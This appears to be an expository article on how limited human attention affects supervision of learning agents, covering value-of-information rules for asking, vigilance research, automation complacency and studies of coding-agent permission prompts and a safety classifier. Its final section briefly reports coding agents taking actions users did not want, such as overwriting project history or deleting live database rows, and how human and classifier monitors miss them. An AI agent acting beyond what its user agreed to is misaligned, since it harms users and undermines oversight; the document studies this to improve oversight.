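# Limited human attention in supervising learning agents, and how person and agent choose when feedback is needed

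## What does it cost a person to supervise a learning agent?

A learning agent is a program or robot that improves its behaviour through experience. People supervise such agents to speed up their learning and to stop mistakes before they do damage. But supervision takes attention, and someone who has to watch a machine all day has gained little by handing it the work. Researchers in machine learning, robotics and human-computer interaction have therefore looked for ways to decide when an agent needs a person's help. Much of their work uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error.

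### Reinforcement learning with a teacher

Picture a delivery robot in an office building. At each step it is in some *state*: its position, its battery charge, the doors its sensors pick up. It takes an *action*, such as turning left, and this brings it to a new state. It also receives a *reward*, a number that scores the result, perhaps +10 for a delivered parcel and −1 for every minute on the way. The rule by which the robot picks an action in each state is its *policy*. Learning means changing the policy so that the expected total of future rewards grows. Designers usually shrink later rewards by a factor γ, at most 1, for each step of delay, so that the robot maximises the expected value of $r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$

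Many algorithms learn how to act by using *Q-values*. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's estimate of the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. If its Q-values are accurate, the agent only has to pick the action with the highest one. Early in training, the Q-values are mostly wrong. The agent corrects them a little after every reward, and occasionally takes a random action to learn about options it has neglected.

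An agent can take a very long time to learn. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance*, Taylor, Nissen and colleagues (2021) mention OpenAI Five, a game-playing system that went through 180 years of simulated play per day of training. They contrast this with their own method, in which three minutes of human guidance saved seven hours of learning in a simulated soccer task.

The *teacher*, a person or another program, guides the *learner*, the agent that is still improving. A teacher can give *advice* by naming the action to take now, demonstrate a whole stretch of good behaviour for the learner to imitate, or rate what the learner did as simply good or bad. As Torrey and Taylor (2013) point out in *Teaching on a Budget*, advice requires the teacher and learner to have the same set of actions, but they may perceive the world differently and learn by different algorithms.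 The learner carries out the advised action and updates its Q-values just as if it had chosen the action itself.

These forms of help require a person's attention at different times. A teacher can record demonstrations whenever they have time, but advice is useful only while the learner is still in the state it concerns, so someone has to be watching at that moment.

### Four costs, and a budget that limits one of them

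The effort of supervision can be divided into four parts. *Watching* is staying with the agent and keeping track of what it does, which takes more effort the longer it lasts, even if nothing happens. *Assessing* is judging whether the agent is about to go wrong in a particular state, and whether that would matter. *Intervening* is giving the advice or taking the controls. *Switching* is leaving another task to attend to the agent, and finding one's place again afterwards.

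Supervision places several burdens on a person, and one can occur without the others. *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (Amir, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) notes that a person in a self-driving car spends less effort deciding whether to take over than actually taking over. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), a mathematical treatment of agents that send questions to a person, assigns one penalty to each question for the interruption and another to each answer for the time it takes the person. If the agent withdraws a question before the person gets to it, only the interruption penalty applies. There is also a penalty for every period in which a task stays unfinished, because leaving the person undisturbed has a downside too.

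Research on advice has mostly put limits on intervening, not on the other three. Torrey and Taylor gave their teacher an *advice budget*, which let it advise the learner in at most $n$ states. The teacher observed every state the learner entered and every action it took, but only giving advice counted against the budget. They set the limit mainly because they hoped trained programs would one day teach people, and human *students* have limited patience and attention. Since the budget was meant to protect whoever received the advice, we can learn little from it about the load on a human teacher.

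A limit on the amount of advice can even lead a teacher to spend more time watching the learner. Suppose a teacher has 1,000 pieces of advice to give (an invented figure). A teacher who advises in every state finishes after 1,000 states. One who advises only in states where it matters, say one in ten, has to watch 10,000 states to give the same amount of advice. Each piece of the second teacher's advice probably helps the learner more, but the teacher has to watch ten times as many states.

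### Two measures of attention

Amir and colleagues kept the advice budget and separately measured the teacher's attention in two ways. The first was the number of states the teacher had to assess to decide whether to give advice. The second was the length of the teaching period, which runs until the last step at which the teacher had to assess a state. They set no limit on either because which one matters depends on the setting, as two of their cases show.

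The first is a person who helps an autonomous car improve its policy. She is in the car whenever it drives, so it hardly matters whether the teaching takes a week or a year. But she would like to read or talk on the way, and each state she has to assess makes her look back at the road. The aim here is to reduce the number of states she assesses and the number of times she must take the wheel.

When an expert comes to a laboratory to train a robot, the session is set aside for teaching, and the expert can do little else between assessments. Assessing fewer states saves the expert almost no time if the session runs as long as before, so the length of the session matters more than the number of assessments.

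A method can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In Amir and colleagues' experiments with the arcade game Pac-Man, one strategy reduced the number of states assessed, which would suit the driver, but lengthened the teaching period, which would annoy the expert.

Neither measure captures how often the person has to switch attention. A thousand states in a row count the same as a thousand scattered over a month, though the scattered ones could mean hundreds of separate interruptions. In Amir and colleagues' joint strategies, a teacher who has started to advise keeps watching until the learner is back on course. This is partly to reduce switching, but Amir and colleagues did not count the switches. Their teacher was also a *simulated teacher*, a trained program standing in for a person, which can assess the last state of a session as easily as the first. People become less watchful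 over a long session, so the same number of states could take a human teacher more effort or lead to worse judgements.

### When is a question worth the interruption?

If attention has a price, an agent should ask for it only when the answer is likely to be worth more. The basic rule fits on one line. Let $p$ be the chance that the person's feedback changes what the agent does, $G$ the average gain when it does, and $C$ the cost of the interruption. Asking pays when

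$$p \times G > C.$$

The left side is what decision theorists call the value of information. Each possible answer adds to it the gain from taking the best action given that answer instead of the action the agent would have taken anyway, weighted by the answer's probability. An answer that doesn't change the action adds nothing.

In another example with invented numbers, the delivery robot stands at a fork, and its Q-value is higher for the left corridor than for the right. There is a 20% chance that a person would send it right, in which case going right would save 10 minutes. The value of asking is therefore 0.2 × 10 = 2 minutes. If the person is waiting for a kettle to boil, reading and answering the question takes her half a minute, so the robot should ask. If she is halfway through drafting a contract, the question takes five minutes of her time, most of it spent finding her place again,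 so the robot should go left without asking and accept the 20% risk that right is faster.

Other changes to the example matter just as much:

- If the wrong corridor ends in a staircase, and a fall means 300 minutes of repairs, the value of asking is 0.2 × 300 = 60 minutes. The robot should ask even in the middle of the contract.
- If the robot has no idea which corridor is better, but both take equally long, $G$ is zero and there is no reason to ask. Uncertainty alone does not justify a question.
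- If the robot would otherwise repeat the error on 20 trips, the answer could be worth up to 0.2 × 10 × 20 = 40 minutes. The true figure is probably much lower, because a reinforcement learner that takes the slow corridor also receives the poor reward, and may correct itself after a trip or two.

All of this assumes that a minute of the robot's time is worth as much as a minute of the person's. If a robot minute is worth a tenth of a human one, the original question is worth only 0.2 human minutes, and the robot should not ask it even while the kettle boils. The rule does not determine this ratio, so someone has to choose it.

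### Where the rule comes from

The rule reached learning agents from research on office software. In the late 1990s Eric Horvitz and others at Microsoft Research were working on the stream of notifications that computers had begun to send their users. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, called human attention "the most valuable and scarcest commodity" in human-computer interaction, and proposed that software should weigh each alert before showing it. A program cannot know for certain what a user is concentrating on, so they had it estimate a probability for each of a set of situations, such as focused writing, browsing or a meeting, from evidence like the calendar, the sound in the room and recent typing. The expected cost of an alert is then the cost of being disturbed in each situation, weighted by the probability of that situation:

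$$\text{ECA} = \sum_j C(A, F_j)\, p(F_j \mid E),$$

where $A$ is the kind of alert, $F_j$ a state of attention and $E$ the evidence.

Users eventually check their email without an alert, so an alert is worth only the delay it saves multiplied by the harm per unit of delay. The software should send the alert when this value exceeds the expected harm from interrupting the user. Similarly, an agent's question is worth less if its supervisor will check in within a few minutes anyway and the matter can wait. Horvitz and colleagues also considered combining several messages into one alert, which adds their values together but disturbs the user only once, with a somewhat more complex alert.

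The cost figures could come from users themselves. In *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, Horvitz and Apacible (2003) asked users how many dollars they would pay to avoid a given disruption in a given situation. They also had people watch videos of themselves at work and mark how costly an interruption would have been at each point, then trained models on those marks to predict the cost from computer activity, calendars, sound and video. In one plotted example, a telephone call had the highest expected cost and a small silent picture on the screen had the lowest. People's own valuations could differ a good deal from the work they actually lose to an interruption.

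*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) extended the reasoning from alerts, which only inform, to software that can act. "Mixed initiative" means that either the person or the program may take the next step. The test case was LookOut, a program that read an incoming email, estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule a meeting, and then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

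Start with only two options, acting and doing nothing. Let $b$ be what the user gains when the program takes a wanted action, and $c$ what the user loses when it takes an unwanted one. The two options are equally good at the probability

$$p^* = \frac{c}{b + c},$$

and above it the program should act. Asking is a middle course. An unwanted question usually annoys less than an unwanted action, and a question before a wanted action is slower than simply doing it. Adding it typically splits the single threshold in two: below the lower one the program does nothing, between the two it asks, and above the upper one it acts. The thresholds move with the user's situation. When the user is deep in another task an unwanted action does more harm, so $c$ rises and the program needs to be surer before it acts.

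Robert Cohn and others at the University of Michigan applied this kind of calculation to agents that make long sequences of decisions. *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain* (Cohn, Maxim and colleagues, 2010) considers an operator who cannot supervise continuously and an agent that must recognise when to ask for help. In *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* (Cohn, Durfee and Singh, 2011), the agent is unsure which rewards the operator cares about, and it can ask what the operator would do in a particular state, including one it has not reached yet. For each possible answer, the agent works out the policy it would then follow and how much better that policy is than its present one, judging both by the new information. The average gain over all answers is the value of the question, and the agent should not ask when the cost of asking is higher. The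 method is "myopic" because it values one question at a time and ignores what the agent could ask later, since planning a whole series of questions would take too much computation.

Recent work on AI agents follows the same basic rule. In *Value of Information* (2026), an agent picks the question with the highest expected gain after subtracting a cost per question, and goes ahead without asking if no question has a positive net gain. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds that this rule can miss the value of an answer that gives the agent permission, even when the agent already expected that answer.

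The weakness is $C$, a flat charge per question. It treats interrupting someone who is waiting for a kettle the same as interrupting someone who is reading a contract, and so omits the difference that Horvitz's group worked hardest to estimate. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) moves back towards the older view by comparing agents at an equal total cost as well as at an equal number of interruptions.

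### Who decides when to ask?

The other two quantities in the rule, $p$ and $G$, are also estimates, and their accuracy depends on who makes them. A learner estimates them from its own Q-values, which are poor early in training. If it is confidently wrong, it sets $p$ close to zero and never asks for feedback. An experienced teacher would estimate both far better, but only by watching the learner, which uses much of the attention the rule was supposed to save.

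Researchers have tried three ways of deciding when a teacher gives advice. In *teacher-initiated* advising, the teacher watches the learner and decides when to step in. In *learner-initiated* advising, the learner decides when to ask, so the teacher can attend to other things until then. In *jointly initiated* advising, the learner decides when to call for the teacher's attention, and the teacher then looks at the state and decides whether to give advice. In 2021, Taylor and colleagues still considered it an open problem when the learner should ask and when the teacher should offer, since the learner can detect where it is uncertain but the teacher understands the task better.

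## How does attention change when people watch a machine that seldom fails?

In teacher-initiated advising, the teacher has to watch the learner throughout and notice when it is about to make a mistake. Psychologists have studied people in similar jobs since the Second World War, first at radar screens and later in automated cockpits. People notice less the longer they watch, and they can be slow to react when they suddenly have to step in after a machine has been doing the work.

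### Mackworth's clock test

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers watched their screens on long flights over the Bay of Biscay for blips that indicated German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to pay attention, but they missed more and more blips as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked for help, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory.

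Mackworth's participants watched a 6-inch pointer move round a plain white surface, one step every second, and had to report when it occasionally skipped a step. According to Shalev (2022), in *Mackworth's Clock Is Still Ticking*, it skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once every hundred steps. Some participants watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

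After the first half-hour, people missed more of the skips, and they stayed less accurate for as long as they kept watching. A half-hour break restored their accuracy to its starting level. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in the US National Research Council's book *Workload Transition*, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% after 30 minutes, then declined more slowly over the rest of the two hours. Psychologists call this fall the *vigilance decrement*. In later experiments with many other tasks, it was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. Someone on a two-hour shift therefore works at the reduced level for most of the shift.

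Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in Vigilance Research*, count the effect among the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but note that its cause is still disputed after more than 75 years.

### Seeing less or reporting less

A person who reports fewer skips may have become worse at telling a skip from a normal step, or may have become more reluctant to report a doubtful one. Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities. Each step leaves the observer with an impression of some strength. Impressions of normal steps vary around one average, impressions of skips vary around a higher one, and the observer reports a skip whenever the impression is stronger than a *criterion* $c$. *Sensitivity* is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

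$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{skip}} - \mu_{\text{normal}}}{\sigma}.$$

Here is an example with invented values, with the criterion measured in standard deviations above the average for normal steps.

| Observer | $d'$ | $c$ | Skips reported | Normal steps reported as skips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| Later, more cautious | 2 | 2 | 50% | 2% |
| Later, less sensitive | 1 | 1 | 50% | 16% |

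Both later observers catch half the skips, so we cannot tell them apart by detection rate alone, as Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond Detection Rate*. They differ in how many false alarms they raise, but in many vigilance experiments people raise hardly any.

Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The Vigilance Decrement*, describe how opinion has shifted between the two explanations, greater caution and lower sensitivity. Most studies of the 1960s and 1970s found that observers grew more cautious, and many found no loss of sensitivity. In 1995 See and others combined 138 conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in the vast majority of them, with a sizeable average effect of 0.71.

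Thomson and others later objected that this loss of sensitivity could be an illusion. An observer who makes almost no false alarms at the start cannot make many fewer later on. If she grows more cautious, only her detections fall, so her calculated sensitivity drops. They tested this by asking people to respond to the names of four-legged animals. One group also saw lures, names of animals without four legs, which produced more false alarms. When the researchers analyzed only the responses to targets and lures, they found that people had become more cautious but no less sensitive.

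Klein and Feltmate accept that false alarm rates near zero can distort measures of sensitivity, but they don't think this justifies rejecting every finding of lost sensitivity. Newer analyses raise the possibility that observers also have short lapses of attention, during which they report nothing. In one large data set, the evidence for lower sensitivity disappeared once the analysis allowed for these lapses.

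The distinction matters when designing a supervisor's job. An observer who has become too cautious might do better if she knew how serious a miss is, while one who has lost sensitivity needs a clearer signal. Neither remedy helps an observer whose mind has wandered. Mackworth told one group that an aircraft was entering a danger zone, where they should expect more skips, but their performance did not change. This suggests that instructions are a weak remedy.

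### Why people miss rare targets more often

Even a perfectly rested observer has a reason to miss rare targets. If one step in two is a skip, a doubtful impression is worth reporting. If one in a hundred is, a doubtful impression is almost certainly a normal step. An observer who wants to make as few errors as possible should place the criterion at

$$c^* = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{1}{d'} \ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi},$$

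where $\pi$ is the share of steps that are skips. With $d' = 2$, such an observer catches 84% of skips when half the steps are skips, 46% when a tenth are, and only about 10% when one in a hundred is.

This observer treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss is instead 99 times as bad, and one step in a hundred is skipped, the criterion returns to 1 and the observer again catches 84% of skips. But over 1,000 steps the observer would raise about 157 false alarms and detect about 8 skips, so if someone supervised a robot this way, most of their stops would be unnecessary.

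People adjust to how often targets appear. Baddeley and Colquhoun showed observers a row of six discs every two seconds, with one disc slightly larger on target trials, and varied the share of target trials from 2% to 36%. The more targets there were, the more of them people detected and the more false alarms they made. Some researchers attribute much of the vigilance decrement to this adjustment. In their account, a new observer expects too many targets, discovers how few there are, and reports fewer and fewer until the number of reports matches the number of targets. This explanation does not rely on fatigue, and Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 published studies that supports it.

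Observers also remember what they learn in practice about how often targets appear. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports several experiments in which people who practised with frequent targets did better afterwards than people who practised with rare ones, whether the later targets were frequent or rare. A supervisor could therefore start with a practice session that contains many errors, even if the machine will seldom make one.

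### Exhausted, bored or unwilling?

Expectations may not explain the whole decrement, and three groups of theories offer other explanations. Overload theories hold that watching is hard work. *Brain Connectivity Analysis Under Semantic Vigilance and Enhanced Mental States* summarises them as claiming that the task uses up limited mental resources faster than the brain can restore them. Underload theories hold that watching is too dull to keep the mind occupied, so thoughts drift. Motivational theories hold that people could keep up their effort but come to spend it on something else, or rest deliberately.

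Overload theories imply that a designer should give the supervisor less to look at, present it more slowly and shorten her shifts. Underload theories imply almost the reverse, that she should have more to do. If the problem is motivation, she needs a reason to care, such as regular reports on how well she is doing.

The experiments support both sides. Observers detect fewer targets when events follow one another faster, even if the share of targets stays the same, which fits the overload explanation. When Jerison asked people to watch three displays at once, their performance fell from the first target onward. But Adams and his associates had observers watch 6 to 36 sources at once for several hours and found little or no decline, although the observers missed many targets throughout. In later experiments, a little extra mental demand helped, but more than a little brought the decline back.

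Practice also affects how well people keep watch. Fisk and Schneider trained people for several hundred trials until detection became automatic, and these people performed steadily throughout the watch. A teacher cannot easily get this kind of practice with a learning agent, because the agent's mistakes change as it improves.

Klein and Feltmate expect no single theory to be sufficient, because several causes can operate at once and in different proportions. Until we know which cause dominates in a given job, giving the supervisor more work is risky. Breaks and feedback are safer choices because Mackworth found that both worked. Noyes's history of research on supervisory control reports that he also found amphetamines helped for a while.

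### Missed failures when automation is steady

Mackworth's participants usually had only the clock to watch. A person who supervises a machine generally has other work, which is often the reason for having the machine. *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports a study of this situation that used a flight simulation on a personal computer. An earlier account, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes the design for 24 participants.

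Each participant steered with a joystick to keep a target centred, and pumped fuel between tanks to hold the levels steady. Meanwhile, a program monitored four gauges and corrected any pointer that moved out of position. Sixteen such malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. When the program missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice and press a key. The participants knew the program was unreliable and that they had to catch what it missed. They also knew they should concentrate on the steering and the fuel.

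For half the participants, the program was equally reliable throughout. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block for some of them and 9 of the 16 for the rest. For the other half, it alternated between these two levels from one block to the next.

In the first ten minutes, the two groups did not differ significantly. In all eleven later blocks, the people with the steady program detected significantly fewer failures. Those with the changeable program detected more than 80% of failures after the fourth block. When the program stopped correcting anything in the last 20 minutes, the people who had worked with the steady program improved but never caught up with the others.

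The rarity of malfunctions does not seem to explain this. Among the people with a steady program, those who had to catch two malfunctions in ten minutes did about as well as those who had to catch seven. Each of these groups probably had only about six people, though, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of the failure rate. The researchers suggest that people form a view of the machine early on, and that steady behaviour gives them no reason to revise it. They call the result *complacency*.

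When participants had only the gauges to monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether the program was steady. Complacency therefore depends a lot on how people divide their attention. A supervisor who shifts attention from a machine that seems to be working well to tasks that are not getting done is behaving sensibly until the machine fails.

A review of later research, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), supports the finding. It concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. Even the better program in the original experiment missed one malfunction in eight, which is low reliability for a machine that anyone would leave alone. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues thought complacency could also limit performance when automation is between 99% and 100%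 reliable, but they did not test this.

### Taking over after passive watching

After noticing a failure, the supervisor still has to work out what is going on and what to do. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task with an expert system, a program that made decisions for them, and then had the system fail. People with poor *situation awareness*, or grasp of what was happening around them, took longer to decide after the failure. Their awareness depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris thought awareness most likely suffered because people went from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

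The *out-of-the-loop problem* is that people who supervise a machine can lose track of the situation it is handling. Someone navigating has to keep the current position and the next turn in mind, but she no longer has to when a program navigates and she only reads its decisions. When the program fails, she has to rebuild this knowledge just when she has the least time to do it.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined the results of many experiments on automation. They found that more automation improves people's performance and reduces their workload while it works, but makes their performance worse when it fails, because they have lost situation awareness. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

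Researchers dispute how far the effect extends beyond simple laboratory tasks. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had expert operators perform realistic control tasks in a full-scale simulator and did not find the predicted trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the simulation and its measures were not a fair test. Jamieson and Skraaning answered in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and remained sceptical. Experienced operators may know their plant well enough to recover quickly, or the simulation may have been too easy to reveal the difference. The evidence for the effect is therefore stronger for people doing a simple task than for professionals running a plant.

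Research on cars is also mixed. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) report that some earlier studies found an unsuitable mental workload in drivers who supervise partial automation, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

### Do interruptions only cost attention?

The rule for asking a question treats an interruption only as a drawback. That is reasonable for someone drafting a contract, but an interruption can help someone watching a clock. In an early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people watched a clock like Mackworth's while responding to flashes of light. Those who watched without a pause detected fewer targets and responded more slowly as time went on. A 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both effects. In another experiment, people who had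 been watching for 40 minutes responded faster after an interruption, and a longer interruption helped more.

Waiting for an interruption also reduces attention. In Mackworth's experiment, people who watched the clock while expecting instructions by telephone did worse overall than those who only watched. After an hour they received a single message to try harder, and their performance rose sharply. Klein and Feltmate attribute the improvement to the interruption, since urging people to be attentive had no effect by itself. Whatever caused the improvement, a supervisor who has to listen for an agent's call while working on something else loses some attention before the agent calls.

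People can return to a task with fairly little loss of performance if the absence is short. In another of their experiments, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues had 18 people do the steering, gauge and fuel tasks by hand for ten minutes, hand one task to a program for ten minutes, and then do all three by hand again. They repeated this four times. While one task was automated, people generally did better on the other two, and when they took it back they did not do significantly worse than before. But the steering score, for example, was an average over ten minutes, so half a minute of poor steering would hardly change it. The participants could also expect the handover and had no failure to sort out, unlike someone whom an agent calls in the middle of a problem.

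### From clocks to learning agents

Unlike Mackworth's observers, a person training a learning agent has plenty to do at first, because the agent makes mistakes constantly. As the agent improves, mistakes become rare, and by then the teacher may have been watching for an hour. The two conditions that make people miss targets, a long watch and a low target rate, get worse together. The agent's constant change might protect the teacher against complacency for a while, as the changeable program did, but that protection would disappear once the agent became reliable.

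A long search for important states makes this worse. Of the two teachers with 1,000 pieces of advice to give, the one who advises in every state watches 1,000 states and the selective one watches 10,000. If the learner takes one step per second, the first teacher finishes in under 17 minutes, before the usual vigilance decrement is complete. The second needs 2 hours and 47 minutes, and for more than two hours of that, detection has usually reached its lowest level. The selective teacher's advice is supposed to be more valuable, but that teacher is less likely to notice when to give it.

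A simulated teacher shows none of this. Taylor and colleagues admit that many studies, including some of their own, rely on such teachers, and that nobody knows how well the results carry over to people. They expect that a method tuned on simulated teachers would need changes to suit human ones. Their open problems include how to keep human teachers engaged and how a teacher's understanding of the task affects the quality of the advice. They also cite a study in which roboticists and people without a robotics background taught a robot by keyboard in significantly different ways, and the difference changed how well some of the algorithms performed.

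A designer could at least make the simulated teacher more like a person by having it, say, miss 10% more mistakes after half an hour, or miss more as mistakes become rarer. The 10% figure would come from people watching a clock rather than teaching, but assuming no decline at all is almost certainly wrong.

When a teacher misses a mistake, a learner that treats silence as approval learns that the mistake was acceptable. If the learner learns only from the advice it gets, the teacher has just lost a chance to correct it.

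Feedback from the learner could help keep its teacher attentive. Mackworth's observers did better when they were told how they were performing. A learner could show how its performance changed after each piece of advice, which would give the teacher some evidence that the effort was worthwhile. However, it cannot identify the mistakes she overlooked, because it did not detect them either.

A display of the learner's uncertainty could show the teacher when to look. People detect targets faster and more accurately when they can predict when the targets will come, and a strong signal is easier to notice than a weak one. But the teacher may stop looking when the display shows little uncertainty. In the experiment on complacency, a green "OK" light stayed on above the gauges whenever the program failed to detect a malfunction. A learner that is confidently wrong would likewise display little uncertainty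 while making a mistake.

### Watch all the time, or wait for a call?

Letting a person do something else until the agent needs her protects her attention by sparing her a long watch, but she then arrives with little idea of what the agent has been doing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper, applies the out-of-the-loop problem to people who oversee AI agents. It argues that oversight as companies now arrange it weakens the abilities that oversight needs, though much of its case rests on studies of other kinds of automation.

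The robot at the fork shows what a poorly informed answer costs. Suppose that the left corridor, which the robot prefers, is the faster one 80% of the time, that a wrong choice costs 10 minutes either way, and that the robot does whatever the person says. Let $q$ be the chance that she picks the faster corridor. When the robot would have been wrong, she saves it 10 minutes if she is right. When it would have been right, she costs it 10 minutes if she is wrong. The value of asking, in minutes, is therefore

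$$0.2 \times 10q - 0.8 \times 10(1-q) = 10q - 8.$$

If she is always right, the benefit of asking her is 2 minutes, as in the original example. It falls to 1 minute if she is right 90% of the time, and to zero at 80%, because the robot does equally well by itself. Below 80%, asking does harm even without counting her time. A person's accuracy can fall that low when she is tired or has just looked up from a contract.

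One compromise is to leave some of the work to the person. *Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human–Machine System Performance* (2014) compared ways of dividing a pilot's simulated tasks between person and computer. Under full automation, the computer located the target, identified it and released the weapon, while under partial automation the pilot released it. Pilots responded faster on a separate monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. A small but regular decision may therefore keep a person more alert than no decision, although she may stop thinking about it if the answer is nearly always "yes".

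Another compromise is to rotate overseers before their attention fails, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. They also recommend adding points where the person has to stop and think. Vigilance experiments suggest turns of well under half an hour, and the flight simulation suggests that ten minutes away from a simple task does little lasting harm. But a second overseer costs money, and each new one has to learn what the agent has been doing.

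How much a designer can rely on an agent's calls for help depends mainly on how long the agent can safely wait for an answer. A delivery robot can stand at a fork while the person studies a map and works out what she missed. A car at 100 km/h travels almost 280 metres in ten seconds, and its driver may have less time than that to respond.

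## How carefully do people check AI agents in use today?

Many programmers now do a job similar to the one in the laboratory experiments with clocks and gauges. They supervise *coding agents*, which are programs built on large language models that write software, run commands on the programmer's computer and try to fix whatever goes wrong. A command can delete files or publish private data, so the agent often shows a *permission prompt* before running one, and the programmer approves or rejects the command.

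### Approving commands and rejecting plans

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 97% of permission prompts under the old system. The new default replaces most prompts with a *classifier*, a language model that reads each proposed command and blocks it if it seems destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate at 93% and warned of *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

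A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, users who check perfectly will approve 97. Anthropic has better evidence of how carefully they check. The same users reject 39% of plans, in which the agent describes what it intends to do before it starts, so they evidently read some of what the agent shows them.

But people reject plans and commands for different reasons. A user may reject a safe plan because she wants something else, while a command usually carries out a plan she has already accepted. In the roughly 400,000 sessions analysed in Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Permission prompts are therefore about how to do the work, which people mostly leave to the agent. There are also far more commands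 than plans, since each user message sets off about ten actions on average.

By June 2026, about half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. People presumably switch off prompts they would have approved anyway, so the 97% approval rate may understate how readily they say yes.

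### Would people notice a dangerous command?

To test how carefully people check AI agents, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, to do what they understood to be a coding study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

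The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. From the published counts we can work out how the two overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' judgement to the classifier's would have stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. That is about 5%, below the testers' average catch rate, so they were a poor backup for the classifier.

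The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This resembles the vigilance decrement, but shorter sessions alone would not have made the testers reliable, because they approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on.

A prompt that people barely read is seldom worth the interruption. Suppose, with invented figures, that one command in 1,000 is dangerous and that each dangerous one leads to ten hours of repairs. A prompt then saves 36 seconds on average if the user catches every dangerous command, about five seconds if she catches 13.6% of them, and less than two if she catches 5%. Reading and answering the prompt may well take longer than that.

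### How far can we trust the comparison?

Anthropic ran this experiment to support a change to its own product. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people might read more carefully when their own files are at stake. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline from 17% to 5% compares different people rather than following the same people as they tired. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the command's position, or how many testers saw the command after 50 prompts. Testers who got that far may have been those who clicked fastest, and they might have missed the command early on too.

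Anthropic also gives no figure for how many harmless commands the testers rejected. Without it, we cannot tell whether later testers were less able to recognise danger or just less inclined to reject commands. The classifier's score also needs a false-alarm rate, since a program that blocks everything would score 100%. In a test described in Anthropic's earlier post, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' real work.

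That post also describes a harder test, using 52 actions the company collected from real sessions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, usually because it identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed change has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. Users know what they meant, so they have an advantage over the classifier on such questions if they read the prompt. Some of the 52 actions were collected because an employee had rejected them.

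Anthropic also has some evidence from ordinary use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. However, users chose their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may do riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they do not measure the risk in an ordinary session.

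The experiment is good evidence that people who click through prompts miss most dangerous commands, but much weaker evidence about people who read every command on an important system. In both posts, the company advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes infrastructure changes themselves.

### Finished code that looks right

Overseeing an agent involves more than answering its prompts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee coding agents. The developers set limits in advance, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. They found the agent's code hard to review, and some took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. According to Mitchell and colleagues, whose position paper shares an author with this study, developers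 also assumed that the agent would follow its plan. A developer who assumes this may check the plan carefully and still miss what the agent does afterwards.

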